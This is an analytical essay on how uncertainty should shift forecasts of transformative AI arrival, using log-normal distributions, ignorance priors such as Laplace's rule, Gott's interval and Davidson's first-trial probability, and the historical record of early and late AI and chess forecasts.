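People who doubt their own forecast of transformative AI usually widen their probability distribution. The wider forecast may or may not be a later one, depending on which parts of the distribution they stretch, and widening can greatly change the chance they give to arrival within the next few years.

### Stretching both sides

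Two numbers describe a log-normal distribution, the kind that the two imaginary forecasters from the start used. One is the median, m, in years from now. The other is the log standard deviation, σ, which sets the width. When σ is 0.5, the 80% interval runs from about half the median to about twice the median. When σ is 1.2, it runs from about a fifth of the median to nearly five times the median. If T is the time until AI arrives, the chance that it arrives within t years is:

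P(T < t) = Φ( ln(t/m) ÷ σ )

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the number in brackets. The table shows the results for two forecasters, before and after each widens their distribution.

| Forecast | 80% interval | Arrival within 10 years | Arrival after 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median 25 years, σ = 0.5 | 13 to 47 years | 3% | 1% |
| Median 25 years, σ = 1.2 | 5 to 116 years | 22% | 18% |
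| Median 4 years, σ = 0.5 | 2 to 8 years | 97% | Under 0.1% |
| Median 4 years, σ = 1.2 | 1 to 19 years | 78% | 0.7% |

The forecaster with the 25-year median has kept that median, but she now thinks arrival within ten years is almost seven times as likely as before. The forecaster with the four-year median is now less sure that AI will arrive within ten years. The two probabilities change by the same number of percentage points because 25 years is 2.5 times ten years, and ten years is 2.5 times four.

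With the median fixed, widening the distribution raises the chance of arrival by any date before the median and lowers it for any later date. For a date before the median, ln(t/m) is negative. Dividing it by a larger σ brings it closer to zero, where Φ is 50%, so the probability rises towards 50%. For a date after the median, ln(t/m) is positive, so the probability falls towards 50%.

So someone who says "AI is probably decades away, but I'm not sure" should give a fair chance to AI arriving in the next ten years. If someone who expects AI in about four years admits more doubt, both early and late arrival become more likely. Her chance of arrival within two years rises from 8% to 28%, and her chance of waiting more than twenty years rises from almost nothing to 9%.

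### Stretching one side

A forecaster can also decide that only one end of her distribution was wrong. Suppose the forecaster with the 25-year median keeps her 10% chance of arrival within 13 years. But she thinks her late end was much too close, so she moves the date by which she is 90% sure of arrival from 47 years away to 116. A log-normal distribution through those two points has a median of 39 years, and the chance she gives to arrival within 25 years falls from 50% to 30%.

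If she doubts only her early estimate, she can move the 10% date from 13 years to five and keep the 90% date at 47 years. Her median is then 16 years, and the chance she gives to arrival within ten years rises from 3% to 29%.

Both new forecasts have a σ of 0.85 on a logarithmic scale, so she has become less sure by the same amount in each, but one median is more than twice the other. To choose between them, she needs a reason to think her errors tend to fall in one direction.

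In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo ran the same model of AI progress, each with his own settings, and then adjusted the results for what the model might have got wrong. Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly because of unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo kept his median and widened both sides of his distribution. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even by 2050.

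Lifland had a reason for going later. He had also pushed his forecast later than the previous model's output, from December 2028 to 2030, and by December 2025 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. This is weak evidence, since he was judging the old forecast by a newer model and not by an actual arrival. But unlike a general feeling of doubt, it is evidence about the direction of the error.

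His doubts about the same model led him to move the date for a different milestone earlier rather than later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives his median for AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks as a year and a half earlier than the model's. The model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy, and he thought both would speed up progress.

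Someone who doubts a specific assumption can usually tell which way that doubt moves a forecast. Kokotajlo's settings, for example, assume that AI's time horizon grows faster than exponentially. When he assumed plain exponential growth instead, the forecast arrival of an Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, it moved to 2030.

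### Humbali and entropy

Some people think that doubt alone pushes a forecast later. The best-known version of this argument is a parody in Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue about attempts to predict when AGI will arrive by comparing computers with brains or evolution. One character, Chris Humbali, keeps asking, "what if you're wrong?"

Humbali notices that Yudkowsky seems to expect AGI well before 2050, which was the median of a report that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. He argues as follows:

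1. Someone who expects AGI before 2050 packs more probability into each of the years before then than the report does.
2. Her distribution therefore has lower entropy.
3. To the extent that she might be wrong, she should move towards higher entropy.
4. So she should move her median later.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If pᵢ is the chance of arrival in year i, the entropy in bits is:

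H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If a forecaster is certain of the year, her forecast has zero entropy. If she spreads her probability evenly over eight years, it has 3 bits, and over 64 years, 6 bits. It seems natural to say that a humbler person's forecast has more entropy, and Humbali is right that entropy can be calculated.

Yudkowsky replies by applying Humbali's rule to a more extreme forecast. Suppose someone gives AGI a median of 50,000 years from now, perhaps because our species has existed for at least that long without building it. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, this distribution has about 17.6 bits of entropy, while the wide 25-year forecast in the table has only 7. By Humbali's measure, the person with the 50,000-year median is far humbler. But she gives AGI only a 1.4% chance of arriving in the next 1,000 years. She is therefore almost 99% sure that no one will build it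 in that time, and Humbali has to admit that he would call her overconfident.

Counting entropy over years automatically favors late dates. If a forecaster doubles her median and keeps the same σ, her entropy rises by exactly one bit, even though she is no less certain in percentage terms. If she instead counts entropy over doublings of the waiting time, so that the step from five years to ten matters as much as the step from 50 to 100, her entropy depends only on σ. Humbali gives no reason for counting in years.

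Even if we count in years, step 2 doesn't always hold. A forecast with a median of 15 years and a σ of 1.2 has 6.2 bits of entropy, while one with a median of 25 years and a σ of 0.5 has 5.7. Someone who switched from the second forecast to the first would become humbler by Humbali's standard while moving her median ten years earlier.

Humbali then argues that a median of about thirty years is as uncertain as anyone could be, because a later median would mean saying that AGI probably won't arrive within thirty years, and an earlier one would mean saying that it probably will. But the same argument works equally well for any other median, such as five years or eighty.

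Finally, he says that his view is the base rate everyone else should return to when they are unsure. By this point he has abandoned the argument from entropy. He is now making a claim about which estimate to fall back on, and he needs to argue for that claim separately.

Humbali is a caricature, and Yudkowsky says that Open Philanthropy doesn't argue the way Humbali does. (Holden Karnofsky, replying for the report's side in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, thinks most of the dialogue's other criticisms are aimed at assumptions the report doesn't make.) But Yudkowsky had recently met someone who seemed offended that he didn't move towards the report's dates whenever he felt unsure. "We can't predict this, so it's probably far off" is a less mathematical version of the same argument.

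### Mixing in a fallback estimate

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which is partly about the safety of particle-physics experiments, offers a better way to model "I might be wrong". It points out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster assuming its main argument is correct. To get an overall probability, we also have to estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed and how likely the disaster would be if it were.

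For timelines, let w be the chance that a forecaster's model is unsound. Then:

P(T < t) = (1 − w) × P_own(T < t) + w × P_fallback(T < t)

The fallback estimate is what she would believe about arrival if she discarded her model. In the earlier example of averaging two forecasters, w is 50% and each forecaster's distribution is the other's fallback.

The forecaster in the table has a median of ten years and a σ of 0.5, and she gives her model a 30% chance of being unsound. The first three fallback distributions are log-normal with a σ of 1.2, and the last has the same chance of arrival every year.

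| Fallback estimate | Arrival within 5 years | New median | Arrival after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (her own model alone) | 8.3% | 10 years | Under 0.1% |
| Median 5 years | 20.8% | 9 years | 0.9% |
| Median 10 years | 14.3% | 10 years | 2.7% |
| Median 25 years | 8.5% | 11.4 years | 8.5% |
| Median 50,000 years | 5.8% | 13.3 years | 30% |

She has the same amount of doubt in every row below the first, so whether her median moves earlier, stays put or moves later depends only on the fallback. For any given date, the new probability lies between her own and the fallback's, and w determines how far it moves toward the fallback's.

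In the row with the 25-year fallback, the median moves later while the chance of very early arrival goes up slightly. Similarly, one commenter on Ord's essay for Forethought says that taking other people's views into account makes his distribution a bit wider and his median later, but also raises his probability of very short timelines.

Doubt also moves a median less than one might expect. Even with the 50,000-year fallback, a 30% chance that her model is unsound delays this forecaster's median by only about three years. To push it past 25 years, she would have to raise that chance to 48%. Similarly, if a sceptic with a median of forty years and a σ of 0.5 gives 30% to a fallback on which AI arrives next year, the sceptic's median falls only to thirty years. But the chance of arrival within ten years rises from 0.3% to 30%, so someone who looked only at the median would miss most of the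 change.

Some people objected that the argument in *Probing the Improbable* might prove too much, since nobody can strictly disprove that dropping a pencil will cause a disaster. The formula suggests an answer, because even without our physics argument, we would know that countless pencils have been dropped without disaster. The fallback probability is therefore tiny, and including it barely changes the estimate. We have no such record for transformative AI, and people disagree widely about the fallback probability.

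A forecaster should also make this correction only once. Lifland and Kokotajlo publish their model's output separately from their final forecasts, so readers can see where they have allowed for the model being wrong. Anyone who asks "but what if you're wrong?" about the final forecast is asking something they have already partly answered. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky's character says that he has wide intervals on both sides of his median, and Humbali replies that these don't count, without asking where they came from. Humbali would have a point if they came from varying the inputs to a single model, because they would then leave out the chance that the whole model is mistaken.

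### What can be said for Humbali

The best defence of Humbali starts from the long late tail. If a forecaster says four years, AI can arrive at most four years earlier than she says, but it can arrive centuries later. Widening her distribution therefore raises the *average* waiting time, much as he expects. With a four-year median, increasing σ from 0.5 to 1.2 raises the average from 4.5 years to 8.2. With a 25-year median, the same change raises it from 28 years to 51.

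But the average depends heavily on a few very late dates, and it is a poor guide to how soon AI might come. In the 25-year case, widening the distribution makes the average later, leaves the median unchanged, and moves the most likely time of arrival earlier, from about 19 years to about six. The claim that uncertainty makes the date "later" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which of these three measures is meant.

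A better argument for his view is that delays are common, because one missing piece can hold up a whole project. Yudkowsky accepts some of this. His character says he moves his own timelines a little later because "actual Time seems to run slower than my attempts to eyeball it". Kokotajlo, whose timelines are short, also felt that caution favoured a somewhat later date, but he had private information that pointed the other way and left his median unchanged.

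If this is Humbali's argument, it is respectable, but it is no longer about generic doubt. He is claiming that forecasts of this kind tend to be too early, which we can check against past forecasts. There are also reasons to expect the opposite error. In the same dialogue, Yudkowsky argues that an estimate based on today's methods will tend to be too late, because researchers keep learning and look for ways to reach the same result with fewer resources. When the Open Philanthropy character objects that he can't call its estimate both uninformative and predictably too late, he concedes that there is "some justice to that". He then says that the estimate provides very little information, and that his own model is a separate reason to expect AGI sooner.

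Humbali is also more likely to be right about people with unusually early dates. If someone's median is one year, almost any fallback she could take seriously has a later median, so mixing it in will make her forecast later. By the same reasoning, someone whose median is a thousand years should expect almost any fallback to make her forecast earlier. Yudkowsky's character avoids moving his forecast later by refusing to treat the people who disagree with him as his equals. Ord wouldn't accept that refusal so readily, because he thinks well-informed people should give real weight to each other's views.

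## Whether there is a neutral estimate to fall back on

Someone who doubts her own forecast has to move towards another estimate, and the result depends heavily on which one she picks. Ideally, that estimate would assume nothing about AI, so she and her critics could agree on it. One candidate from statistics is the ignorance prior, a probability distribution meant to express knowing almost nothing about a question. If ignorance led to only one distribution over arrival dates, everyone would have the same starting point.

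### Laplace's rule

The best-known ignorance prior comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. To apply his method to AI, treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Then:

1. Averaged over all values of p, the chance of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1).
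2. The chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1).
3. So after n failures, the chance of m more failures is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).
4. The chance of success within the next m years is whatever remains:

P = m/(n + m + 1)

To use this formula, we have to decide when the failures began. The table tries three dates.

| Start of the count | Years without success | Chance within ten years | Even chance by |
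|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when AlexNet convinced most of the field that neural networks worked | 14 | 40% | 2041 |
| 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop founded AI as a field | 70 | 12% | 2097 |
| 50,000 years ago, as a rough date for modern humans | 50,000 | 0.02% | About 50,000 years from now |

The three rows are based on the same ignorance about p and the same fact, that nobody has built transformative AI yet. But the chance that someone builds it in the next ten years is 2,000 times higher in the first row than in the last.

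Choosing a start date means deciding which failures count as evidence. If we count from 1956, we assume that a year of work on the computers of the 1960s is as much evidence about the difficulty of AI as a year of work today. If we count from 2012, we assume that earlier methods never had much of a chance, so their failure hardly matters. If we count from 50,000 years ago, we treat each year of hunter-gatherer life as a failed attempt to build AI. In his 2021 report, Tom Davidson suggests starting at a time before which failure is very little evidence about the chance of success afterwards. Besides 1956, he considers 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols, and 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. His rule is sensible, but applying it requires some view of what building AI takes.

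He also shows that very early start dates mislead because technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times, so an ancient year should count for less than a modern one. When he weighted the years by economic growth, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted for only 220 modern years. When he weighted them by technological progress instead, measured by French income per person, it counted for 139. Under Laplace's rule, a start in 5000 BC gives about a 0.14% chance of success in the next ten years if all years count equally, but 3% to 5% with these weights.

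Even with a fixed start date, the estimate depends on which ignorance prior is used. Another standard one, named after Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight on values of p close to 0 and 1, because many things are either almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. Counting from 1956, it gives about 6% for the next ten years, about half of Laplace's 12.3%. The length of a trial matters much less by now, since counting each month as a trial only raises Laplace's figure to 12.5%.

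People's idea of the neutral estimate also changes over time. In a scene set in 1988 in Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Humbali insists that anyone unsure of their own model should centre their forecast on 2010. The dialogue attributes this date to the roboticist Hans Moravec, though readers objected that Moravec's book put human-level machines around 2028. In a later scene, set in 2020, Humbali is just as sure that the neutral date is 2050. Moravec based his forecast on when computers would match the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky points out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody thinks AGI was due when we could supply a computer with 20 watts. So a comparison with the brain is useful only if we already know which of its resources matters.

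### Gott's interval

The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a different way to forecast from ignorance. If you encounter something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that you are in the middle 95% of its lifespan. In that range, between 2.5% and 97.5% of its lifespan has passed, so its remaining time is between 1/39 and 39 times its current age.

The relevant period for AI is the effort to build it, which has lasted 70 years counting from 1956. The 95% interval for the remaining wait therefore runs from 70 ÷ 39 to 70 × 39, or from about 1.8 to 2,730 years, which puts arrival between 2028 and about 4756.

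Gott's reasoning also gives a 50% chance that the wait is shorter than 70 years and a 12.5% chance that it is shorter than ten, so the interval's high upper end doesn't make it an argument for a late date. These are almost exactly Laplace's figures for 1956, so the two methods don't confirm each other. Gott's interval gives someone with no other information a reason not to be confident either that AI will arrive within a few years or that it won't arrive this century. The interval also depends on the start date, and counting from 2012 changes it to between four months and 546 years.

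The method assumes that the search will eventually succeed and that we are observing it at a random moment. Davidson gives an example in which we clearly know more than that. If a new building has been standing for a month, it would be silly to expect it to stand for only another month, because we know that most buildings last much longer.

A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* questions the assumption that we are at a random moment in the search for AI, because far more people think about AI timelines now than in 1960. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, half of everyone who ever asks when it will arrive will ask during the last doubling. If that number grew as fast as AI research papers have, at about 11% a year, there would be a 50% chance of AI within a little over six years, instead of within 70. But the few people who asked in 1960 would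 have got the same answer and been wrong. Forecasters therefore also have to choose whether to treat us as a random moment in the search or as a random person asking about it, and ignorance about when AI will arrive doesn't settle that choice.

### Davidson's first-trial probability

Davidson tried to improve on Laplace's rule by adding a little knowledge. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort was going into AI and that it hadn't yet produced AGI, and he asks what that person should believe. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, the framework still treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success.

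He mainly objects that the initial probabilities from Laplace's rule are far too high. Before any failures, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Nobody in 1956 should have thought AGI was that easy, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

So he replaces the 50% with a "first-trial probability", the chance that the first year's work would succeed. If this is 1/N, the formula in its simplest version becomes:

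P = m/(n + m + N − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The table shows the chance of AGI within the next ten years for several first-trial probabilities.

| First-trial probability | Counting from 2012 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 50,000 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 40% | 12% | 0.02% |
| 1/100 | 8.1% | 5.6% | 0.02% |
| 1/300 | 3.1% | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.02% |

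Whether we start counting in 1956 or 2012 hardly matters if the first-trial probability is low. Someone who gave the first year a 1 in 300 chance of success expected the search to take about 300 years, so 70 years of failure don't surprise her much, but her forecast depends mostly on the 1 in 300 she chose.

He estimates that number from four reference classes. The most relevant is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years, and settles on 1/300 after adjusting for having picked successes. Famous mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. This class has the best data but is probably the least relevant to AI. The other two classes, both about technologies that would transform society, give upper limits of around 1/100. He calls all of these arguments "fairly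 weak" and favours a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

### Counting researchers or computing power

A calendar year is an odd unit of research effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. He assumes that a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, as American research did between 1930 and 2014. At a growth rate of 11% a year, AI goes through about two and a half times as many trials as a typical field. This raises his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

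He does the same for computing power, counting each 1% increase in the amount used for the largest AI system so far as a trial. Prices were falling and spending was rising quickly, so he expected a large share of all the trials up to 2036 to come after 2020. His central estimate is 15%. It rises to 28% if he also assumes a high first-trial probability and a late start date.

He gets his overall figure of 8% by giving 30% weight to each of the three ways of counting and 10% to AGI being impossible, then adjusting the weights for the failures so far. His range of 1% to 18% comes from changing several of these choices at once. He says he set the weights by intuition.

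The objections mostly concern the idea of a trial. One, which he discusses in his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, is that inventing AGI isn't like rolling the same die every year, because researchers build on earlier work. He tested models in which several steps have to happen in order. The chance of success was much lower in the first decades, but after about 50 years it was within a factor of two of his simpler model's, because he didn't assume he knew how many steps were left. Knowing that number could change the answer enormously. In 2021, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. If AGI had needed three unrelated breakthroughs, each sought without success since 1956, the chance would have been 0.8%.

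Joe Halpern, the reviewer who preferred a set of probability measures to a single one, also worried about events that would change the odds partway, such as a government hostile to AI research. He thought the report's central figure was probably as reasonable as any other single number, but he wouldn't have bet money on it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* argued that the prior is "useless" because there is no clear-cut "first trial" to give a probability to. The framework is still useful for showing how little past failures alone can justify, but the commenter is right that its most important input doesn't correspond to anything we can observe.

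Davidson hadn't tested his method on the past either. He suggests listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter and checking how well the method would have forecast them. The work made him more suspicious of priors justified by their simplicity or symmetry, and he advises using real reference classes wherever possible.

### Is a default near zero safest?

A sceptic may say that if these methods disagree so much, the safest default is a probability close to zero. Someone who answers "not this decade" about every ambitious technology will usually be right.

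Suppose researchers are working on ten technologies that would each transform the world. If Laplace's rule gave each a 12% chance of arriving in the next ten years, we should expect about one to arrive in that time and another in most later decades, which is much faster than history suggests. In a similar check, Davidson expects fewer than half a success per decade from ten such projects, and he uses this to keep his first-trial probability below 1/100. Half a success from ten projects is still an average of 5% each, which is low but not close to zero.

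We should also expect a record of false alarms if the default is right. Garfinkel, writing about threats to human survival and not about timing, thinks it can be reasonable to give a newly described danger something like a 10% chance at first. If that is the right figure, looking into such dangers should usually make us less worried. Similarly, if ten technologies each have a 10% chance of arriving in a decade, a person who dismisses all ten will be right about nine of them on average, but that record doesn't show that the chances were close to zero.

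A default near zero requires some claim beyond ignorance. A sceptic could choose a first-trial probability of 1/3,000, which gives about a 0.3% chance of AGI in the next ten years, but she would then be claiming that in 1956 there was an even chance of AGI taking about 3,000 years or more. She could instead count every prehistoric year as a full attempt, or name several breakthroughs that are still missing. Naming missing breakthroughs might well be a good argument, but it is an argument about AI, so she can't also say that she knows nothing.

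None of these methods lets someone who claims ignorance be nearly certain that AI will arrive late, or that it will arrive early. Laplace's rule with the 1956 start gives about an even chance of arrival by 2100. Even the 2012 start, which favours short timelines the most of the three, gives a 60% chance that AI takes more than ten years and a 23% chance that it takes more than fifty.

### What the evidence since 2021 changes

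These priors leave out, by design, what AI can do, how fast it is improving and what researchers expect. They can be updated for two things that have happened since Davidson wrote.

The first is that time has passed. He calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%, because there would be fewer years left and more failures to account for.

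The second is that computing power has grown quickly. In the lower of his two scenarios, the largest training run of 2036 would use about 2,000 times as much computing power as GPT-3, the largest when he wrote. If computing power triples every year, roughly the pace Benjamin Todd reports for AI as a whole, training runs would reach that size in only seven years. It therefore makes sense to use his higher scenario, which raises the estimate based on computing power from 15% to 20%. That estimate is only one of the three he averages, so the overall figure rises by a point or two. The lost years lower it by more, which leaves roughly 5%.

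The evidence that he excluded matters much more. AI systems now complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours, and they speed up some AI research. To judge how far this should move someone from 5%, we have to ask how likely it would be in each case. Suppose that if AGI is going to arrive by 2036, there was an 80% chance of seeing AI this capable by now. If AGI is going to arrive later, the chance of seeing it might have been anything from 4% to 40%:

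| Chance of today's AI if AGI comes after 2036 | Strength of the evidence | New chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 to 1 | About 10% |
| 10% | 8 to 1 | About 30% |
| 4% | 20 to 1 | About 51% |

People who think language models are a dead end would choose something like the first row. In their view, a machine can learn to write code and pass exams decades before anyone works out how to make it learn as efficiently as a person. People who expect AGI soon would choose the last row, because they think it would be strange to see AI this capable if the remaining problems still needed decades of work. The prior can't settle this disagreement about how AI works.

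The forecasts from the start of the report fit within this range, though they concern different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. Starting from 5%, they would need evidence of about 5 to 1 to reach that figure, and Toby Ord would need about 19 to 1 to reach his median of 2038. Someone who wanted to be 90% sure of AGI by 2036 would need about 170 to 1, which is hard to get from a few years of progress that people still interpret so differently. A sceptic who wanted to go from 5% to below 1% would need evidence of more than 5 to 1 in the other direction.

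People can easily use the same evidence twice in these calculations. Someone who starts counting in 2012 because neural networks have worked so well since then has already used much of their success to reach 40%. If she then treats that success as fresh evidence of 8 to 1, she will reach 84% without learning anything new. A sceptic makes the same mistake if she chooses a tiny first-trial probability because AI still can't learn efficiently, and then lowers her estimate again for the same reason.

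## Whether past AI forecasts erred early or late

Past AI forecasts have erred in both directions. Leading researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected human-level AI far too soon, while in 2021 and 2022 most forecasters expected language models to improve far too slowly. If nearly all the errors had been in one direction, anyone who doubted a new forecast would have a reason to move it the other way, but the mixed record gives no such reason.

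### The early optimists

Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be solving the hardest scientific problems by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would "substantially" solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

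Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the originals of some of the other famous predictions and found that later writers exaggerate them. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article's reliability is also in doubt because it made a factual error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

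Donald Michie's survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence, because it didn't depend on who chose to make a public prediction. The most common answer, given by 42%, was more than fifty years, which has been right so far. Another 32% said between twenty and fifty years, and 27% said twenty or less. Unless today's systems count as human-level AI, the median respondent's forecast was too early.

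The field seems to have learned from its early forecasts. Muehlhauser found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a possibility for the next few decades. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that captured specialist knowledge for narrow tasks. So the common complaint that AI researchers have always promised human-level AI in twenty years is wrong about a long period when they mostly made no such promise.

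### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

The best-known attempt to measure the pattern is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). It used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the 50% date if there was one, the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the median answer if the prediction came from a group.

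Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected the theory because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

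They concluded that there were strong grounds for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any AI timeline, not that everyone should move their dates later.

The collection isn't a fair sample of expert opinion. As MIRI acknowledged, people who thought AI was imminent were probably more likely to say so in public. About 70% of the individual forecasts in a later version came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

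Researchers removed duplicates and other problem entries from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, leaving 65 predictions. All six from before 1980 gave a wait for AI shorter than the median of thirty years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Predictions from before and after 2000 otherwise looked much alike. In public statements, people predicted AI roughly a decade earlier than similar people did in surveys. This is a reason to be wary of public statements, but it doesn't show whether the survey answers are right.

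Using failed predictions to measure bias has a more basic problem. Until human-level AI arrives, a forecast of its date can only fail by being too early. Suppose a hundred people name dates spread evenly from 1985 to 2085, and AI arrives in 2035. Their average forecast would be exactly right, but by 2012, 27 of them would already have missed, all by being too early.

### Forty years of guesses about chess

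Forecasts of when a computer would beat the world chess champion can be checked, because IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. People had been guessing the date since the 1950s.

Early forecasts about computer chess expected success too soon. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes how David Levy, a strong player, bet the AI researcher John McCarthy £500 in 1968 that no program would beat him within ten years. Michie took half of McCarthy's side, and Levy won in 1978. By then opinion was becoming more cautious. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts in 1984 couldn't agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human.

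Later forecasts often predicted milestones too late. Scientific American (1990) reports that Kasparov was asked in January 1988 whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000 and answered, "No way." Ten months later, the program Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen.

Two-thirds of the people surveyed at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship also predicted too late a date for a computer to beat the world champion. In Phelps and Whitley (1993), *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, an online discussion of the survey, a contributor puts the median answer at about 2000 and the average at 2005. The typical respondent was therefore only about three years late.

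| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer is world champion within ten years | 30 years too early |
| 1986 | Levy, by extending the trend in programs' ratings | Champion level in 1994 | 3 years too early |
| 1989 | Levy, in the survey | 2014 | 17 years too late |
| 1989 | Median respondent | About 2000 | 3 years too late |
| 1993 | Robert Hyatt | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years too late |

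Levy forecast much more accurately with a graph than with his own judgement. Hyatt, who worked on chess programs, had predicted 2000 in the survey. He then spent years trying to get his program to judge whether an isolated passed pawn was a strength or a weakness, and pushed his forecast back by at least ten years. The difficulty was real, but it was a poor basis for predicting the date, since Deep Blue won four years after he revised his forecast.

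### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded their answers and found no overall bias, since six milestones had come later than the median forecast and six earlier. The researchers had been too optimistic about games and robots, and too pessimistic about language and programming.

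Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts looked very inaccurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones had arrived by June 2023, all sooner than the median forecast. ChatGPT reached five of them about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. Respondents also forecast 2027 for a poker milestone that a program had reached in 2019.

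This result was partly bound to be one-sided. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no forecast could have proved too early by 2023. But respondents had given eight of the 32 milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. With well-calibrated forecasts, we would expect about three such cases at most, so respondents probably underestimated the pace of progress.

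Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. Someone who always answers "six years" would be right in 2016 about something that happens in 2022, but about six years late if surveyed again that summer.

The surveys also suggest that respondents may not think much about the dates they give. In 2016 the researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. When Grace asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2138, which is 77 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. In December 2024 the answers to the two questions were still 56 years apart.

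AI Impacts also distinguishes between asking for the year when a milestone reaches a given probability and asking for its probability by a given year. The two methods should give consistent answers, but in 2016, for one image-recognition milestone, researchers who were asked for a year gave 2020 as the 50% date, while those who were asked for a probability gave 50% by 2026. Some differences in wording change the answers by more than a five- or ten-year correction for optimism or pessimism would.

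### Benchmarks, spending and public attention

Forecasts of test scores are easier to grade. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best AI scores on two tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, and MATH of problems from high-school competitions. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper describe the results on Planned Obsolescence:

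| Test | Best score when the test came out | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH. In 2022 he made new forecasts for the following year, and the actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he was slightly too optimistic about MATH and slightly too pessimistic about MMLU. Raising his new MATH forecast to correct for the 2021 errors would have made it less accurate.

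The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included the same two tests. Steinhardt thought the AI researchers did reasonably well, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost $100–180 million, while Cotra thought the figure would probably pass $1 billion by 2025.

The superforecasters in that tournament gave a 50% chance of an advanced AI system by 2060. Their answers about economic growth were less coherent. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that they gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The probability for 2100 should be at least as high, because the period up to 2100 includes the period up to 2070.

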